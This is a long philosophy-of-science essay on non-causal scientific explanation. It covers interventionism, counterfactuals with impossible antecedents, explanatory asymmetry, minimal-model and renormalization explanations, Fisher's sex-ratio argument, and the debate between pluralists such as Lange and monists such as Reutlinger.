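Many philosophers inferred from Woodward's book that interventions belong only to causal explanation. If changing X is a way of changing Y, they say, then X causes Y. Emmerson calls this *intervention puritanism* and thinks it is false. His main example comes from Jaegwon Kim. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow at that moment, however far away she was. No signal had to reach her, and it is hard to think of a law of nature that connects the two events. Kim concluded that the death did not cause the widowhood.

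Still, preventing Socrates' death would have prevented Xanthippe's widowhood, for example if his friend Crito had knocked the hemlock from his hand. A divorce before his death would also have kept her from becoming a widow, but it would not have saved him. Woodward accepts the example in his 2018 chapter and says that "brings about" describes it better than "causes".

Emmerson makes the same claim about wholes and their parts. A diamond is hard because of how its carbon atoms are arranged, and the only way to change its hardness is to rearrange them. The arrangement doesn't cause the hardness, since the two are present in the same place at the same time. He also discusses *Mimosa pudica*, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions and lose pressure, and their tissue collapses. Chemicals that block the ions' movement stop the folding. The mimosa is a less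 clear case than the diamond, because the steps from ion release to pressure loss to collapse are causal. Emmerson treats them as one variable to isolate the link he considers non-causal.

Kareem Khalifa and colleagues objected in 2020 that intervening on the parts of a thing is already intervening on the whole. The experimenter would then be a common cause of both changes, so nobody could use interventions to tell a real dependence from a mere correlation. Emmerson replies by contrasting the diamond with a spurious correlation. Xanthippe is a widow exactly when the set whose only member is Socrates does not exist, because both facts depend on whether Socrates exists. Nobody can change one fact by changing the other. In the diamond, the atoms and the hardness do not both depend on some third thing, and any change to the hardness has to be made by changing the atoms.

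The reply answers the charge of spurious correlation. But to say that a change "goes through" the atoms, one must already believe that hardness depends on atoms and not the reverse, so the notion of an intervention doesn't explain where the direction of a non-causal dependence comes from. Woodward's own definition is similarly limited because it uses the word "cause".

Emmerson defends only physically possible interventions, and he leaves the Königsberg bridges out of his argument. He reports Lange's view that the example would require an impossible intervention. It would if someone had to make Euler's theorem false, but building a bridge is physically possible.

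### If the theorem had been false

Suppose we vary the mathematics itself and ask what would have happened if 23 had been divisible by three. Under the standard theory of counterfactuals, developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, we take the possible situations where the "if" clause is true and consider those most like the actual one. But 23 isn't divisible by three in any possible situation, and in such cases the theory counts every counterfactual with that "if" clause as true. According to the theory, then, it is true both that the mother would have succeeded in dividing her strawberries and that she would have failed. We therefore can't use such counterfactuals to find out what the outcome depends on.

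Jansson and Saatsi can avoid the difficulty by changing the number of strawberries and keeping the arithmetic fixed. Hitchcock and Woodward did the same when they changed the amount of water and kept the plant formula fixed, and nobody objected that they should have varied the formula.

A critic may feel that this gives arithmetic too small a role, since only the strawberries make a difference. In 2017, Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley defended a bolder view, on which mathematical facts also make a difference to what happens. They reject the standard theory of counterfactuals and evaluate those with impossible antecedents at impossible worlds, which are descriptions of how things could not have been. "If 23 had been divisible by three, she would have succeeded" can then be true while "if 23 had been divisible by three, she would have failed" is false.

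It is hard to decide what such a world is like. If 23 is three times some whole number, that number should lie between 7 and 8, because 3 × 7 = 21 and 3 × 8 = 24, but no whole number does. One can keep the other facts of arithmetic and accept a contradiction, but then one needs a logic in which a contradiction doesn't entail everything. Or one can also change some of the other facts, but then it is unclear which ones to change and whether the result still describes what happens to strawberries. Some choices give the answer Baron and his colleagues want, but it would be better to have a reason for them that doesn't depend on already knowing the answer.

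Explanations within mathematics can't avoid this problem so easily, because when a mathematician asks why a theorem holds, there may be no strawberries or bridges to vary. Reutlinger, Colyvan and Krzyzanowska (2020), in *The Prospects for a Monist Theory of Non-Causal Explanation*, extend the counterfactual theory to pure mathematics and accept that it then needs counterfactuals with impossible antecedents. But the objection has little force against explanations of a particular city, plant or network, because we can nearly always vary something about the system itself. The extra dimension of space is an intermediate case, since no one could add it, but supposing that it existed involves no contradiction.

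### Which way the dependence runs

A pendulum's period T in seconds depends on its length l in metres and the gravitational acceleration g according to the formula

T ≈ 2π√(l/g)

A pendulum's length explains its period, but its period doesn't explain its length, even though the same formula gives either one from the other. A pendulum 1 metre long takes about 2 seconds to swing back and forth, and one 4 metres long takes about 4. It is natural to say that if the period had been 4 seconds, the length would have been 4 metres. Woodward can account for the asymmetry because one can change the period by lengthening the cord, but can't lengthen the cord by changing the period. A theory that does without interventions needs some other account of the asymmetry.

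Reutlinger's conditions don't provide one. The generalization can again be Euler's theorem, and the auxiliary statements can be that Königsberg's bridges form a connected system and that no walk crosses each bridge exactly once. Together these entail that the number of areas of land with an odd number of bridges is neither zero nor two. All the statements are true, and if there had been such a walk, the number would have been zero or two. So the impossibility of the walk meets every condition for explaining why that many areas had an odd number of bridges. But the actual reason was where people had built the bridges. Emmerson cites Stefan Roski as making the same objection to Reutlinger's theory.

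Jansson and Saatsi propose a further test: the actual value of what does the explaining must fix the actual value of what is explained. Having 23 strawberries fixes that they don't divide evenly by three. But their not dividing evenly can't explain why there are 23, since there could also be 22 or 25. Likewise, the numbers of bridges at Königsberg's four landmasses (5, 3, 3 and 3) fix that no walk crosses every bridge exactly once, but the lack of such a walk doesn't fix those numbers, because endless other layouts also lack one.

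The condition works when many values of the explanans go with one value of the explanandum. When the values match one to one, it doesn't determine which explains which. This happens in Jansson and Saatsi's own treatment of the round tour, which uses one variable for whether every landmass has an even number of bridges and another for whether a round tour is possible. In a connected system, each variable determines the other. They answer that evenness depends only on the bridges and not on whether there is a tour. But whether there is a tour also depends only on the bridges, so this doesn't separate the two. They could insist on citing the number of bridges at each of the four landmasses instead of the summary "not all even". The condition would then work again, but the direction of the explanation would seem to depend on how finely one describes the bridges.

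Lange argued in 2019 that accounts of this type need "something more than mere counterfactual dependence", and that it is not obvious that they can borrow it from causal explanation. He thinks different considerations determine what explains what in different non-causal explanations. One response is to bring interventions back. Jäntgen's *Facing asymmetry* proposes a "quasi-interventionist" theory for both causal and non-causal explanations, and Emmerson's defence takes a similar approach. Buijsman offers a separate answer for software. Interventions do give the right result for Königsberg, because a council has to change the bridges to make the walk possible, and cannot get a new bridge by making the walk possible first.

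They do not help with the orbits, where the order of explanation really is in dispute. In 1802 William Paley argued that space has three dimensions because orbits are stable, and later writers have offered arguments of this kind as explanations of why it has three. The determinacy condition favours Woodward's order if the question is exactly how many dimensions space has, since under the same kind of law orbits would also be stable in two dimensions. If the question is only whether space has more than three, stability and dimension each determine the other, and the condition favours neither order.

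## The view that showing what does not matter explains

Woodward's most radical option, dropping the what-if requirement, would let scientists explain an outcome by showing what makes no difference to it. Batterman and Rice had already defended such a view in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). *Minimal models* are highly simplified models that share a pattern of behaviour with real systems but leave out most of their detail. Batterman and Rice argue that such a model can explain real systems even if it looks almost nothing like them. On their view, it gets its explanatory power from an account of why a whole class of systems, including the model, behaves alike despite their differences.

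Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, introduces the idea with rainbows. Explaining why this evening's rainbow has bands of a certain spacing and brightness may require describing the drops in this evening's shower. We can also ask why all rainbows show the same pattern, although the drops vary in size and shape with wind and temperature. Batterman thinks that even a description of the drops in every shower that ever produced a rainbow might not answer that question.

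### A fluid on a grid

Batterman and Rice's main example is a computer model of flowing liquid called the lattice gas automaton. It works as follows:

1. Put particles on a grid in which every point has six neighbours, and give each particle one of the six directions.
2. Move every particle one step in its direction.
3. Wherever particles meet and their momenta add up to zero, turn each of them through 60 degrees.
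4. Repeat this many times with thousands of particles, then average their motion over patches of the grid.

For example, two particles that meet head-on leave in opposite directions along a different line. There are still two of them, and their momenta still cancel.

The averaged motion in the simulation closely follows the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use for fluids of all kinds, even though real water molecules move at many speeds in every direction and don't sit on a grid. In a simulated pipe, the momentum is greatest in the middle and falls to zero at the walls along a parabola. Halfway from the centre to the wall it is three quarters of its peak, just as in a real liquid flowing smoothly through a pipe.

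The model and real fluids have three features in common. Each particle influences only those close to it (locality). Collisions change neither the number of particles nor their total momentum (conservation). And on a large scale no direction is special (symmetry). It is tempting to say that the model explains how water flows because it represents these features correctly. Batterman and Rice call this a *common features account*, and they put most theories of explanatory models under that heading, including those that require a model to describe the causes at work in its target. They object that such accounts leave three questions open:

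- Why does the behaviour require these features?
- Why do the remaining details make no difference?
- Why do very different fluids have these features in common?

Defenders of this view look for answers in the *renormalization group*, a method physicists use to explain some surprising similarities in how different materials change from one state to another.

### Averaging until the differences vanish

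In a sealed kettle, boiling water and its vapour exist side by side, and the water is much denser. As the temperature and pressure rise, the two densities approach each other, and at 374 °C the difference disappears. This is the *critical point* of water. Carbon dioxide reaches its own at only 31 °C. But close to their critical points, all fluids lose the difference in the same way:

Ψ ∝ ε^β

Here Ψ is the difference in density, and ε is how far the temperature is below the critical temperature, as a fraction of the critical temperature. The exponent β is about 0.33, so bringing the fluid eight times closer to its critical temperature roughly halves the difference in density. In 1945 the physicist E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids relative to their critical values, and all the points fell on one curve.

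Some magnets also have the same exponent, which is stranger. A magnet loses its magnetization when heated to a critical temperature, and Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, gives β ≈ 0.33 for magnets that can point only along one axis and for certain alloys as they lose the regular arrangement of their atoms. Reutlinger applied his theory to this sharing of exponents, called *universality*. Physicists put systems with the same exponents in one *universality class*.

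As long as the forces between particles have a short range, the class depends only on the number of dimensions of the system and on how many numbers it takes to describe the quantity that vanishes at the critical point. In a flat magnetic film β is 1/8, so the step that halves the magnetization of a solid block reduces that of a film by less than a quarter. Magnetization along a single axis takes one number to describe, as does a difference in density. Measurements alone can mislead about which class a system belongs to. In the figures from 1971 that Batterman reproduces, superfluid helium has an exponent of 0.359, close enough for him to group it with ordinary fluids, whereas Rodriguez assigns it to a different class.

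Explanations of all this usually start with the Ising model, a grid of arrows that point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. Physicists invented it in the 1920s to explain magnetism. It contradicts what they later learned about the source of magnetism, but it still gives the right exponents for both magnets and fluids.

A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 arrows, a little over a million, can be simplified in rounds. Each round divides the grid into two-by-two blocks and replaces each block with one arrow that points the way most of its four arrows point, with a coin toss if they are split evenly. It then shrinks the new grid until neighbouring arrows are as far apart as they were before. After five rounds, 1,024 arrows remain, each standing for 1,024 of the original ones.

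Near the critical point, this procedure removes detail but keeps the overall pattern. The grid contains patches of up arrows inside patches of down arrows inside larger patches of up arrows, and so on at every size. Averaging removes the smallest patches, but shrinking then reduces slightly larger ones to that size, so the grid looks much as it did before.

Physicists can calculate how each round changes the forces between the arrows. Suppose that two magnets at their critical temperatures differ in how strongly each arrow affects those two places away, and that each round halves this difference (an illustrative figure). After ten rounds, less than a thousandth of it remains. Both magnets approach the same *fixed point*, a state that further averaging leaves unchanged. But a small departure from the critical temperature grows with every round. How fast it grows depends only on the fixed point,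 and these growth rates determine the exponents. All systems that approach the same fixed point must therefore have the same exponents, whatever they are made of.

Batterman and Rice apply this reasoning to the lattice gas. Averaging takes real fluids and the grid model to the same fixed point, so the details it removes are irrelevant to how they flow on a large scale. The members of the class share locality, conservation and symmetry. According to Batterman and Rice, physicists discover these shared features as a by-product of working out which systems belong to the class.

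### Sons and daughters

Batterman and Rice's other example comes from biology. Many species have about as many males as females, and the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher explained why in 1930. Suppose a population of 100 males and 300 females produces 1,200 offspring. Each has one father and one mother, so males have 12 offspring on average and females only 4. Parents with an inherited tendency to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren than other parents, and the tendency will spread. As it spreads, males become more common and the advantage shrinks, until it disappears when the numbers are equal. If females are the rarer sex, a tendency to have daughters spreads in the same way.

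This assumes that a son costs his parents as much food and effort as a daughter. In general, if C_M is the average cost of a son and C_F that of a daughter, the proportion of females settles at

C_M / (C_M + C_F)

Batterman and Rice say that populations with equal numbers of males and females share a feature, which they call a *linear substitution cost*. Povich (2017), in *Model and World*, takes this to mean that sons and daughters require the same resources to raise, on average. If sons required twice as much, two thirds of the offspring would be female.

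Fisher's model leaves out nearly everything a zoologist would want to know about a species, such as how its members choose their mates. Batterman and Rice again say that the model explains because these details don't matter, and that merely citing the equal resources needed to raise sons and daughters would not be enough. But averaging in blocks of four doesn't apply to animals, and as Povich points out, Batterman and Rice don't say which mathematical method replaces renormalization here. Fisher's argument already contains part of the answer. The mating system makes no difference to the average number of offspring for males or females, because every offspring has exactly one father and one mother. In the population above, a single male could father all 1,200 offspring, and the average for males would still be 12.

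### Is it a list of shared features after all?

Lange replied to Batterman and Rice in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”* (2015). One of his objections is that if the lattice gas explains how water flows because both are in the same class, then water should also explain how the lattice gas flows. But scientists don't explain the behaviour of a simple model by citing a messy real system.

McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, answers that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain. They want to explain why many different fluids flow alike, and their explanation is the mathematics that puts the fluids in one class. The lattice gas is just another member of that class, so the question of whether it explains water or water explains it does not arise. This disposes of the objection, but on McKenna's reading, the model alone explains nothing about the water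 in any particular pipe. One can explain that water's behaviour only after showing that the water belongs to the class.

Lange also argues that the account becomes the kind of account it was meant to replace, because approaching the same fixed point is itself a feature that all members of the class share. Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, similarly argues that physicists explain universality by finding properties that microscopically different systems have in common. McKenna grants that the fixed point is a common feature in some sense. But he says that we can't learn from it how accurate a model has to be, and that citing it explains nothing unless we also know how the averaging removes irrelevant detail.

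McKenna is right that "they approach the same fixed point" would mean little to someone who had never heard of the averaging. But Lange and Reutlinger can also cite the number of dimensions and the short range of the forces, which are ordinary properties of magnets and fluids, and treat the mathematics as the generalization that connects these properties to the exponent. Batterman and Rice also need such properties to distinguish a solid magnet from a film. The remaining dispute is whether the mathematics explains anything beyond what the shared properties explain.

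Batterman and Rice think that showing what does not matter explains what a system does, because it answers their three questions. Lange doubts that an explanation has to answer them. He says that if a symmetry explains how a fluid flows, the explanation isn't incomplete just because someone can ask why the symmetry holds. Povich adds that we could explain almost nothing if we could never cite something that itself needs explaining.

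Povich also gives the example of apples, tomatoes and bowling balls, which all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. We can explain this without knowing why their colour makes no difference, and there may be no good answer to why such different things are all round. He even finds Batterman explaining something this way. In a 2000 paper, Batterman supposed that physics had found the only two physical properties that matter for pain in humans, reptiles and Martians, and wrote that we would then have our explanation of how such different creatures can all feel pain.

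The comparison explains well why different fluids have the same features. But renormalization doesn't explain why no direction is special in water, and answering that question requires studying water molecules.

It is a weaker answer to the question of why the other details are irrelevant. We don't expect a tomato's colour to affect how it rolls. But a magnet's behaviour near its critical point results entirely from the forces between its parts, as Rodriguez stresses, so it is surprising that the details of those forces hardly matter. McKenna similarly points out that unless we know why the details are irrelevant, the match between the lattice gas and a real fluid could be a coincidence, and an engineer wouldn't know how far to rely on the model.

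Povich also answers that renormalization shows only *that* the details are irrelevant, not *why*. He compares the cerebellum, which seems to be irrelevant to consciousness although it has more neurons than the cerebral cortex. Knowing that it is irrelevant doesn't tell us why it is. However, what we know about the cerebellum is more like Guggenheim's curve than like renormalization. Measuring one fluid after another would also show that the details are irrelevant without showing why. The renormalization calculation shows how a difference in the forces shrinks with each round of averaging, and it is hard to see what else an answer to the "why" question would contain. Povich allows that the distinction is blurry for the lattice gas. Batterman and Rice have the stronger argument on this point.

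### What the pattern depends on

Even so, the calculation might explain by showing what the behaviour depends on. Povich thinks that a model explains a behaviour if it gives correct information about what the behaviour depends on, causally or otherwise, because this information lets people answer what-if questions. On this view, renormalization is a way to find those dependencies. His best example is liquid crystals, which don't obey the ordinary Navier–Stokes equations. Many have rod-shaped molecules that tend to point the same way, so one direction is special, and physicists have to add terms to the equations to describe how they flow. Water has no special direction, and this symmetry therefore makes a difference to how it flows.

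Hitchcock and Woodward would ask whether this claim is about water or some other liquid, since giving water rod-shaped molecules seems to turn it into a different substance. But many liquid crystals become ordinary liquids when heated, because their molecules no longer line up. The same sample can therefore have the symmetry at one temperature and lack it at another, as a same-object counterfactual requires.

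For the sex ratio, Povich imagines injecting all the male offspring in a population, over many generations, with something whose only effect is to speed up their metabolism, so that they take more resources to raise. The proportion of males will fall below half. To the objection that this changes the males' metabolism and not the resources needed to raise them, Povich replies that in this case changing the metabolism *is* changing the resources needed. The prediction concerns how this very population would respond, so Fisher's model meets Hitchcock and Woodward's standard without appealing to irrelevance.

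Conservation is harder to treat this way. We can imagine particles popping in and out of existence, and we may even be able to use physics to work out how a fluid would then behave, but Povich still counts the flow's dependence on a conservation law as non-causal.

Jansson and Saatsi name Batterman and Rice among their opponents, and the test they used on the strawberries also works on magnets. Suppose a student learns that the exponent would be the same if the magnet contained different atoms, but nothing about what would change it. She still has no idea why the exponent is 0.33 and not 0.5. If she then learns that the exponent would be 1/8 in a film, she begins to understand where the number comes from, though she has learned nothing more about what is irrelevant.

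Batterman's answer would be that the student is asking the wrong question. He complains that his critics keep misidentifying the explanandum, which for him is not the value of the exponent but its stability, the fact that it stays the same when the microscopic details change. Rodriguez makes the difference clear by setting out an explanation of a single magnet's exponent:

This magnet is three-dimensional, and one number describes its magnetization.

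Every critical system with these two properties has β ≈ 0.33.

Therefore this magnet has β ≈ 0.33.

The argument is valid, and it may be enough for someone studying only one magnet. But its middle line is the claim that universality holds, so the argument can't explain why that claim is true.

### Other systems inside the explanation

The explanation of the middle line must include facts about other systems. For the gardener, the neighbouring plant was only evidence, and the formula for her own plant would explain its height just as well if the neighbouring plant had never existed. But the explanation of universality describes where averaging takes each system in a space of possible systems, including many that nobody has ever built. If we removed all but one magnet from that space, there would be no differences between systems, so we could no longer say that those differences disappear.

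By Batterman and Rice's standard, the sibling reply in the modular-addition example doesn't qualify as an explanation, because the man who gave it can't say why the different starting weights make no difference to the procedure a network learns. Unless he can, his sibling network has the same status as the neighbour's plant.

One can also read the explanation of universality as being about a single system. The physicist Leo Kadanoff, whom Batterman follows here, described the differences between systems with a quantity λ that runs from 0 to 1. Changing λ might turn nickel into iron, which compares two metals, or it might strengthen the forces between more distant neighbours inside one magnet. In the second case, the explanation shows that this magnet's exponent would have been the same if those forces had been stronger.

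On Hitchcock and Woodward's account, that information explains nothing about the exponent, because a change that leaves the exponent the same is not a testing intervention. But it does bear on why this magnet's exponent is so insensitive to its internal forces. Batterman and Rice's opponents can again ask what would have had to be different for the exponent to be sensitive to those forces. Rodriguez's summary suggests an answer. He says that dimension and the number of components determine the class only when the forces have a short range, so if the forces reached far enough across the magnet, their range could matter too. The stability that Batterman wants to explain therefore also depends on conditions that could have been different, and a theory based on what-if questions can accommodate it. But the theory then has to accept explanations whose main premise is about a whole class of systems,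 which Hitchcock and Woodward did not need to do for the plant.

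## The view that there is more than one kind of explanation

When an aeroplane accelerates for take-off, a helium balloon in the cabin drifts forwards, although the passengers feel pushed back. One explanation is that air piles up at the rear of the cabin, and the higher pressure there pushes the light balloon towards the front. Another uses the principle from general relativity that acceleration has the same effects as gravity. The aeroplane's acceleration acts like an extra backward pull of gravity, and a helium balloon floats the opposite way to gravity's pull. Wesley Salmon held in 1989 that both explanations are legitimate, as Lange reports in *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations* (2011). The pressure explanation describes the causes at work, while the relativity explanation treats the balloon's motion as an instance of a principle that covers much else.

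Pluralists think that explanations work in more than one way, and they deny that all explanations work by answering what-if questions. Their opponents, *monists* such as Reutlinger and Povich, think that one account covers every explanation.

### Explanation by constraint

Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, begins with a mother who keeps trying to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. She fails every time because 23 is not divisible by three. Lange agrees that she would have succeeded with 24 strawberries, or with 22 strawberries and two children, and he counts the numbers of strawberries and children as causes of her failure. But he thinks the explanation works by showing that she could not have succeeded, rather than by citing those causes.

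The mother would have failed under any laws of nature, whereas a stone, which can't hover in mid-air, might have done so if the law of gravity had been different. Her failure is therefore more necessary than any causal law could make it, and Lange calls an explanation that shows this an *explanation by constraint*. Someone who tells her about 24 strawberries says something true but, on Lange's view, doesn't explain why her attempts with 23 were hopeless.

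One might object that arithmetic doesn't stop a strawberry from splitting in two while the mother hands it out, and that only an ordinary causal fact rules this out. Lange replies that anyone who asks why she couldn't divide the strawberries evenly already takes the numbers as fixed. Likewise, if one of Königsberg's bridges had collapsed during a walk, nobody would have counted the walk as an attempt to cross those seven bridges.

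Lange (2023), in *Explanations by Constraint*, defines a constraint as an explanatory principle that would still have held if the ordinary laws of nature had been different. To make this precise, he calls a set of truths *stable* if all its members would still have been true under any supposition consistent with the whole set. The laws of nature form a stable set, but the facts about where the cats on your block are don't, because a loud noise would have driven the cats away. Lange suggests that some laws, such as the conservation of energy, also belong to a smaller stable set that leaves out the laws of particular forces, and that the truths of mathematics form a smaller one still. Truths that belong to a smaller stable set have a stronger kind of necessity. So Lange also relies on counterfactuals, but on ones about what would have stayed the same.

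Whether a law explains a fact can depend on whether the law is a constraint. By Archimedes' principle, water pushes a submerged stone upwards with a force equal to the weight of the water the stone displaces. A physicist can derive this from the water's pressure, which is greater below the stone than above it. She can also derive it from the conservation of energy. If she slowly raises a 5-kilogram stone that displaces 2 kilograms of water, 2 kilograms of water sink the same distance to fill the gap. She needs only enough energy to raise 3 kilograms, so the water must be supporting the other 2.

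Lange says that this second derivation relies on a constraint only if energy would have to be conserved no matter what forces existed. If gravity, electricity and the other forces each conserve energy for separate reasons, the general law is a coincidence, and most of it is irrelevant to the stone.

Lange's most instructive example is a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the weight of another. It has at least four positions in which it can stay at rest, because each of its two rods can point straight up or straight down. One can find these positions by calculating the forces. But there is also an argument that ignores the details of the forces. Two angles fix the pendulum's position, and each returns to its starting value after a full turn, so the possible positions form a surface like that of a doughnut. If we treat the potential energy at each position as a height, the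 surface has hills and valleys. The pendulum can rest at a peak, at the bottom of a valley, or at a saddle, the lowest point of a ridge between two peaks. Leaving aside irregular landscapes, such as those with three-way saddles, every doughnut obeys the equation

peaks + valley bottoms − saddles = 0

There must be at least one peak and one valley bottom, so there are at least two saddles, which makes four resting positions.

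The doughnut argument also applies to a double pendulum with lopsided weights and springs attached. Like a plain double pendulum, it has at least four resting positions. Calculating the forces on each pendulum would give the right numbers but make the agreement look like a coincidence. Lange concludes that only the doughnut argument explains the agreement.

Saatsi (2018), in *A Pluralist Account of Non-Causal Explanations in Science and Mathematics*, objects that the number of resting positions also depends on the forces, and describes forces that would produce at least eight. This doesn't show that Lange's minimum depends on which forces are at work, because a pendulum with eight resting positions still has at least four. A monist would do better to ask what would happen if this same pendulum's lower joint were welded. The pendulum would then have only one angle, its positions would form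 a circle, and the guaranteed minimum would fall from four to two.

### Kitcher's unification

Philip Kitcher gives similar systems a more direct role. On his account, to explain something is to derive it using an *argument pattern*, a template that we can fill in for many cases. For example, a physicist can use the same template for a falling stone, the moon or a pendulum, listing the forces on the body, adding them up, dividing by its mass and working out how it will move. For Kitcher, the explanatory patterns are those that together best unify what we know, by letting us derive as many facts as possible from a few strict patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) says that the choice of patterns rests on "global features of the claims we accept".

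For Kitcher, the derivation of the stone's fall is an explanation partly because the same pattern also covers the moon, so the moon does more than provide evidence about the stone. He therefore seems committed to preferring the explanation of the neural circuit that occurs in both snails and humans, which Hitchcock and Woodward reject.

His account is most appealing when the thing to be explained is a pattern. In London, newborn boys outnumbered newborn girls in each of the 82 years from 1629 to 1710. In a passage that Lange quotes, Kitcher says even a full description of the causes of all those births would not show that this was more than "a gigantic coincidence". An evolutionary explanation like Fisher's would show that it was more than a coincidence.

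But covering many cases isn't enough to explain them. The rule that a storm follows when the barometer falls covers many storms without explaining why they happen. Kitcher can answer that a pattern starting from a drop in air pressure covers both the storms and the barometers, and so unifies more. Margaret Morrison's objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is harder to answer. Newton unified the motions of planets and falling bodies, but he could not describe how gravity acts across the space between them. The Jesuit Louis Castel complained in 1734 that Newton offered mathematics where readers needed a physical reason.

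Even on Kitcher's account, a pattern explains a system only if the system fits it. If the target network doesn't represent numbers as points on a circle, the sibling reply doesn't explain its output, no matter how many other networks represent them that way.

### Do answers to what-if questions do the explaining?

Khalifa, Doble and Millson, in *Counterfactuals and Explanatory Pluralism*, first argue that Reutlinger's conditions admit too much. Their example is Moore's law, which they write as

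transistors per chip = 2^((year − 1975)/1.5)

This gives four transistors for 1978 and implies there would have been only one if the year had been 1975. They say it meets Reutlinger's conditions, but the date doesn't explain why chips have so many transistors. Requiring interventions would exclude Moore's law, because nobody can change a chip by changing only the date. But they argue that this requirement would also exclude explanations of a whole by its parts, the objection Emmerson tried to answer with the diamond.

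Khalifa and colleagues' main objection is that an explanation might support counterfactuals about change without explaining by means of them. This objection would stand even if every explanation answered some what-if question. Similarly, every car has human designers, but that isn't what makes it work, since a car designed by another intelligent species would carry people just as well. Khalifa and colleagues give two examples of such explanations.

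One example is that, at every moment, some pair of opposite points on the equator have exactly the same temperature. Suppose it is 30 degrees at one point and 26 at the point opposite, a difference of 4. If we move both points eastwards until they have changed places, the difference becomes −4. Temperature varies along the equator without jumps, so the difference must pass through 0 on the way. Such a pair must therefore exist, whatever the weather. Khalifa and colleagues think this proof explains why the pair exists, and that the explanation doesn't need to include how things could have been otherwise.

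A monist can reply that there might have been no such pair if temperatures could jump. Khalifa and colleagues answer that a jump would break the laws of physics. If those laws are part of what temperature is, a jump is impossible, and the monist's counterfactual is trivially true on the standard theory of counterfactuals, as is any counterfactual that supposes 23 is divisible by three.

But the monist can choose a better example. A closed metal ring must also have two opposite points at the same temperature. If someone cuts through it at one point, cools one end to 10 degrees and heats the other to 30, the temperature can rise evenly along the metal, so that any two opposite points differ by 10 degrees. So whether some pair of opposite points must have the same temperature depends on whether the ring is closed, and we can see this without supposing anything impossible.

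Khalifa and colleagues could still call the sawn ring incidental, because the proof about closed rings works without it. Saatsi has an argument against that answer too. If necessity alone explained an outcome, any proof that the outcome was necessary should explain it well. But given that masses add, "because 1 + 1 = 2" shows that two one-kilogram objects must have a combined mass of two kilograms, yet it explains very little about why they do.

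Lange might accept this as an explanation, since he thinks mathematics explains the facts in textbook word problems. He would then have to say why it is so much poorer than Euler's explanation of the bridges. The obvious difference is that Euler's also shows which layouts would have allowed the walk. This is the monist's best case, though Saatsi admits it is an open question how many of Lange's other examples the what-if approach can cover.

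The other example comes from renormalization. Monists have tried to explain why fluids and magnets share an exponent by citing their dimension and symmetry. Khalifa and colleagues ask instead why all the systems with that exponent have the same dimension and symmetry. They propose this answer:

No difference in microscopic detail among these systems leads to a difference in their dimension or symmetry.

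Any difference in dimension or symmetry would have come from a difference in microscopic detail.

Therefore these systems all have the same dimension and symmetry.

The pluralists' first premise, taken from renormalization, is that certain changes to a system would make no difference to its behavior. Monists, who hold that there is only one kind of explanation, can't reply by citing the dimension and symmetry that the systems share, because those are now what needs to be explained.

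A monist should doubt that renormalization answers this question. Physicists start from a system's dimension and calculate the exponent. The calculation doesn't explain why a magnetic film is flat, which is because somebody made it that way. Khalifa and colleagues quote the physicist Michael Fisher to show that scientists do ask such questions, but Fisher wanted to explain why the exponent depends only on dimension and symmetry. His question has at least a partial what-if answer, which involves the range of the forces.

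Khalifa and colleagues also suspect that dimension and symmetry are only background conditions. They compare them to Priscilla's birth, without which she would not have bought a cup of coffee, but which doesn't explain why she bought it. The comparison is a poor one for dimension, because going from a solid magnet to a film changes the exponent, whereas Priscilla's birth doesn't help explain why she bought coffee rather than tea.

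They concede that every explanation may support some counterfactual about change, and they offer their objections more to invite discussion than to refute.

### What pluralists rule out

The view that explanations can work in several ways risks letting any true and relevant remark count as an explanation. For example, Bas van Fraassen held that an explanation answers a why-question and that the context determines what makes an answer relevant. Povich recounts that critics replied that this would allow astrological explanations in some contexts.

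Khalifa and colleagues list several functions of explanations, including unifying knowledge, giving information people could use to intervene, and showing that something had to happen. They add that an argument may serve one of these functions without being an explanation. This qualification rules out some bad cases but provides no way to recognise them.

Under Lange's more definite test, an explanation by constraint may use only facts that are more necessary than causal laws and facts that the questioner treats as part of the task or arrangement. The test rules out the claim that planets have elliptical orbits because the distances from any point of an orbit to two fixed points add up to the same total, and any such curve is an ellipse. Both parts of the claim are at least approximately true, but they don't explain the orbits, and the fact about the distances is of neither kind that the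 test allows.

By this test, the arithmetic reply doesn't explain why the target outputs 11, because it relies on the premise that the target adds correctly. That premise is no more necessary than a causal law, and the questioner hasn't taken it for granted.

Lange also limits how much the mathematics explains. Some cicadas have life cycles of 13 or 17 years, and biologists have suggested that prime-numbered cycles help them avoid predators with regular cycles of their own. A cicada with a 12-year cycle would coincide with a 4-year predator every 12 years, but one with a 13-year cycle would do so only every 52 years. Arithmetic explains why the longer gap occurs, but Lange counts the explanation of why cicadas evolved such cycles as causal, because it concerns natural selection.

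Lange makes the same distinction in linguistics. Charles Kemp and Terry Regier found in 2012 that most languages' words for relatives strike a nearly optimal balance between being simple and informative. They explain this balance by pressures on how people communicate. Those pressures don't explain why no possible vocabulary could be both simpler and more informative, which Lange treats as a separate question.

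Unification has a further limit. Lange agrees with Hitchcock and Woodward that joining two unrelated laws doesn't produce a better explanation, and he thinks it destroys the original one. For example, Coulomb's law explains the electric force between two charges, but an arbitrary combination of Coulomb's law and Newton's law of gravity does not.

Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, argue that Lange's account still counts too much as explanation because it can't account for the direction of explanation, a difficulty it shares with Reutlinger's. What-if questions don't exclude every bad case by themselves either. If a collector couldn't arrange her stamps in a nine-by-nine square, she wouldn't have 81 of them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the fact that 9 × 9 = 81 doesn't explain why she has 81 stamps. Monists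 therefore need extra conditions too, so needing them doesn't count against pluralism in particular.

Pluralists may also believe that explanations have something in common. Pincock, in *Mathematics and Explanation*, defends both pluralism and an account of what all explanations share. In an interview with 3:16am, Lange said that the different kinds are "species of the same genus", partly because explaining similarities is closely connected to showing that they are not coincidences.

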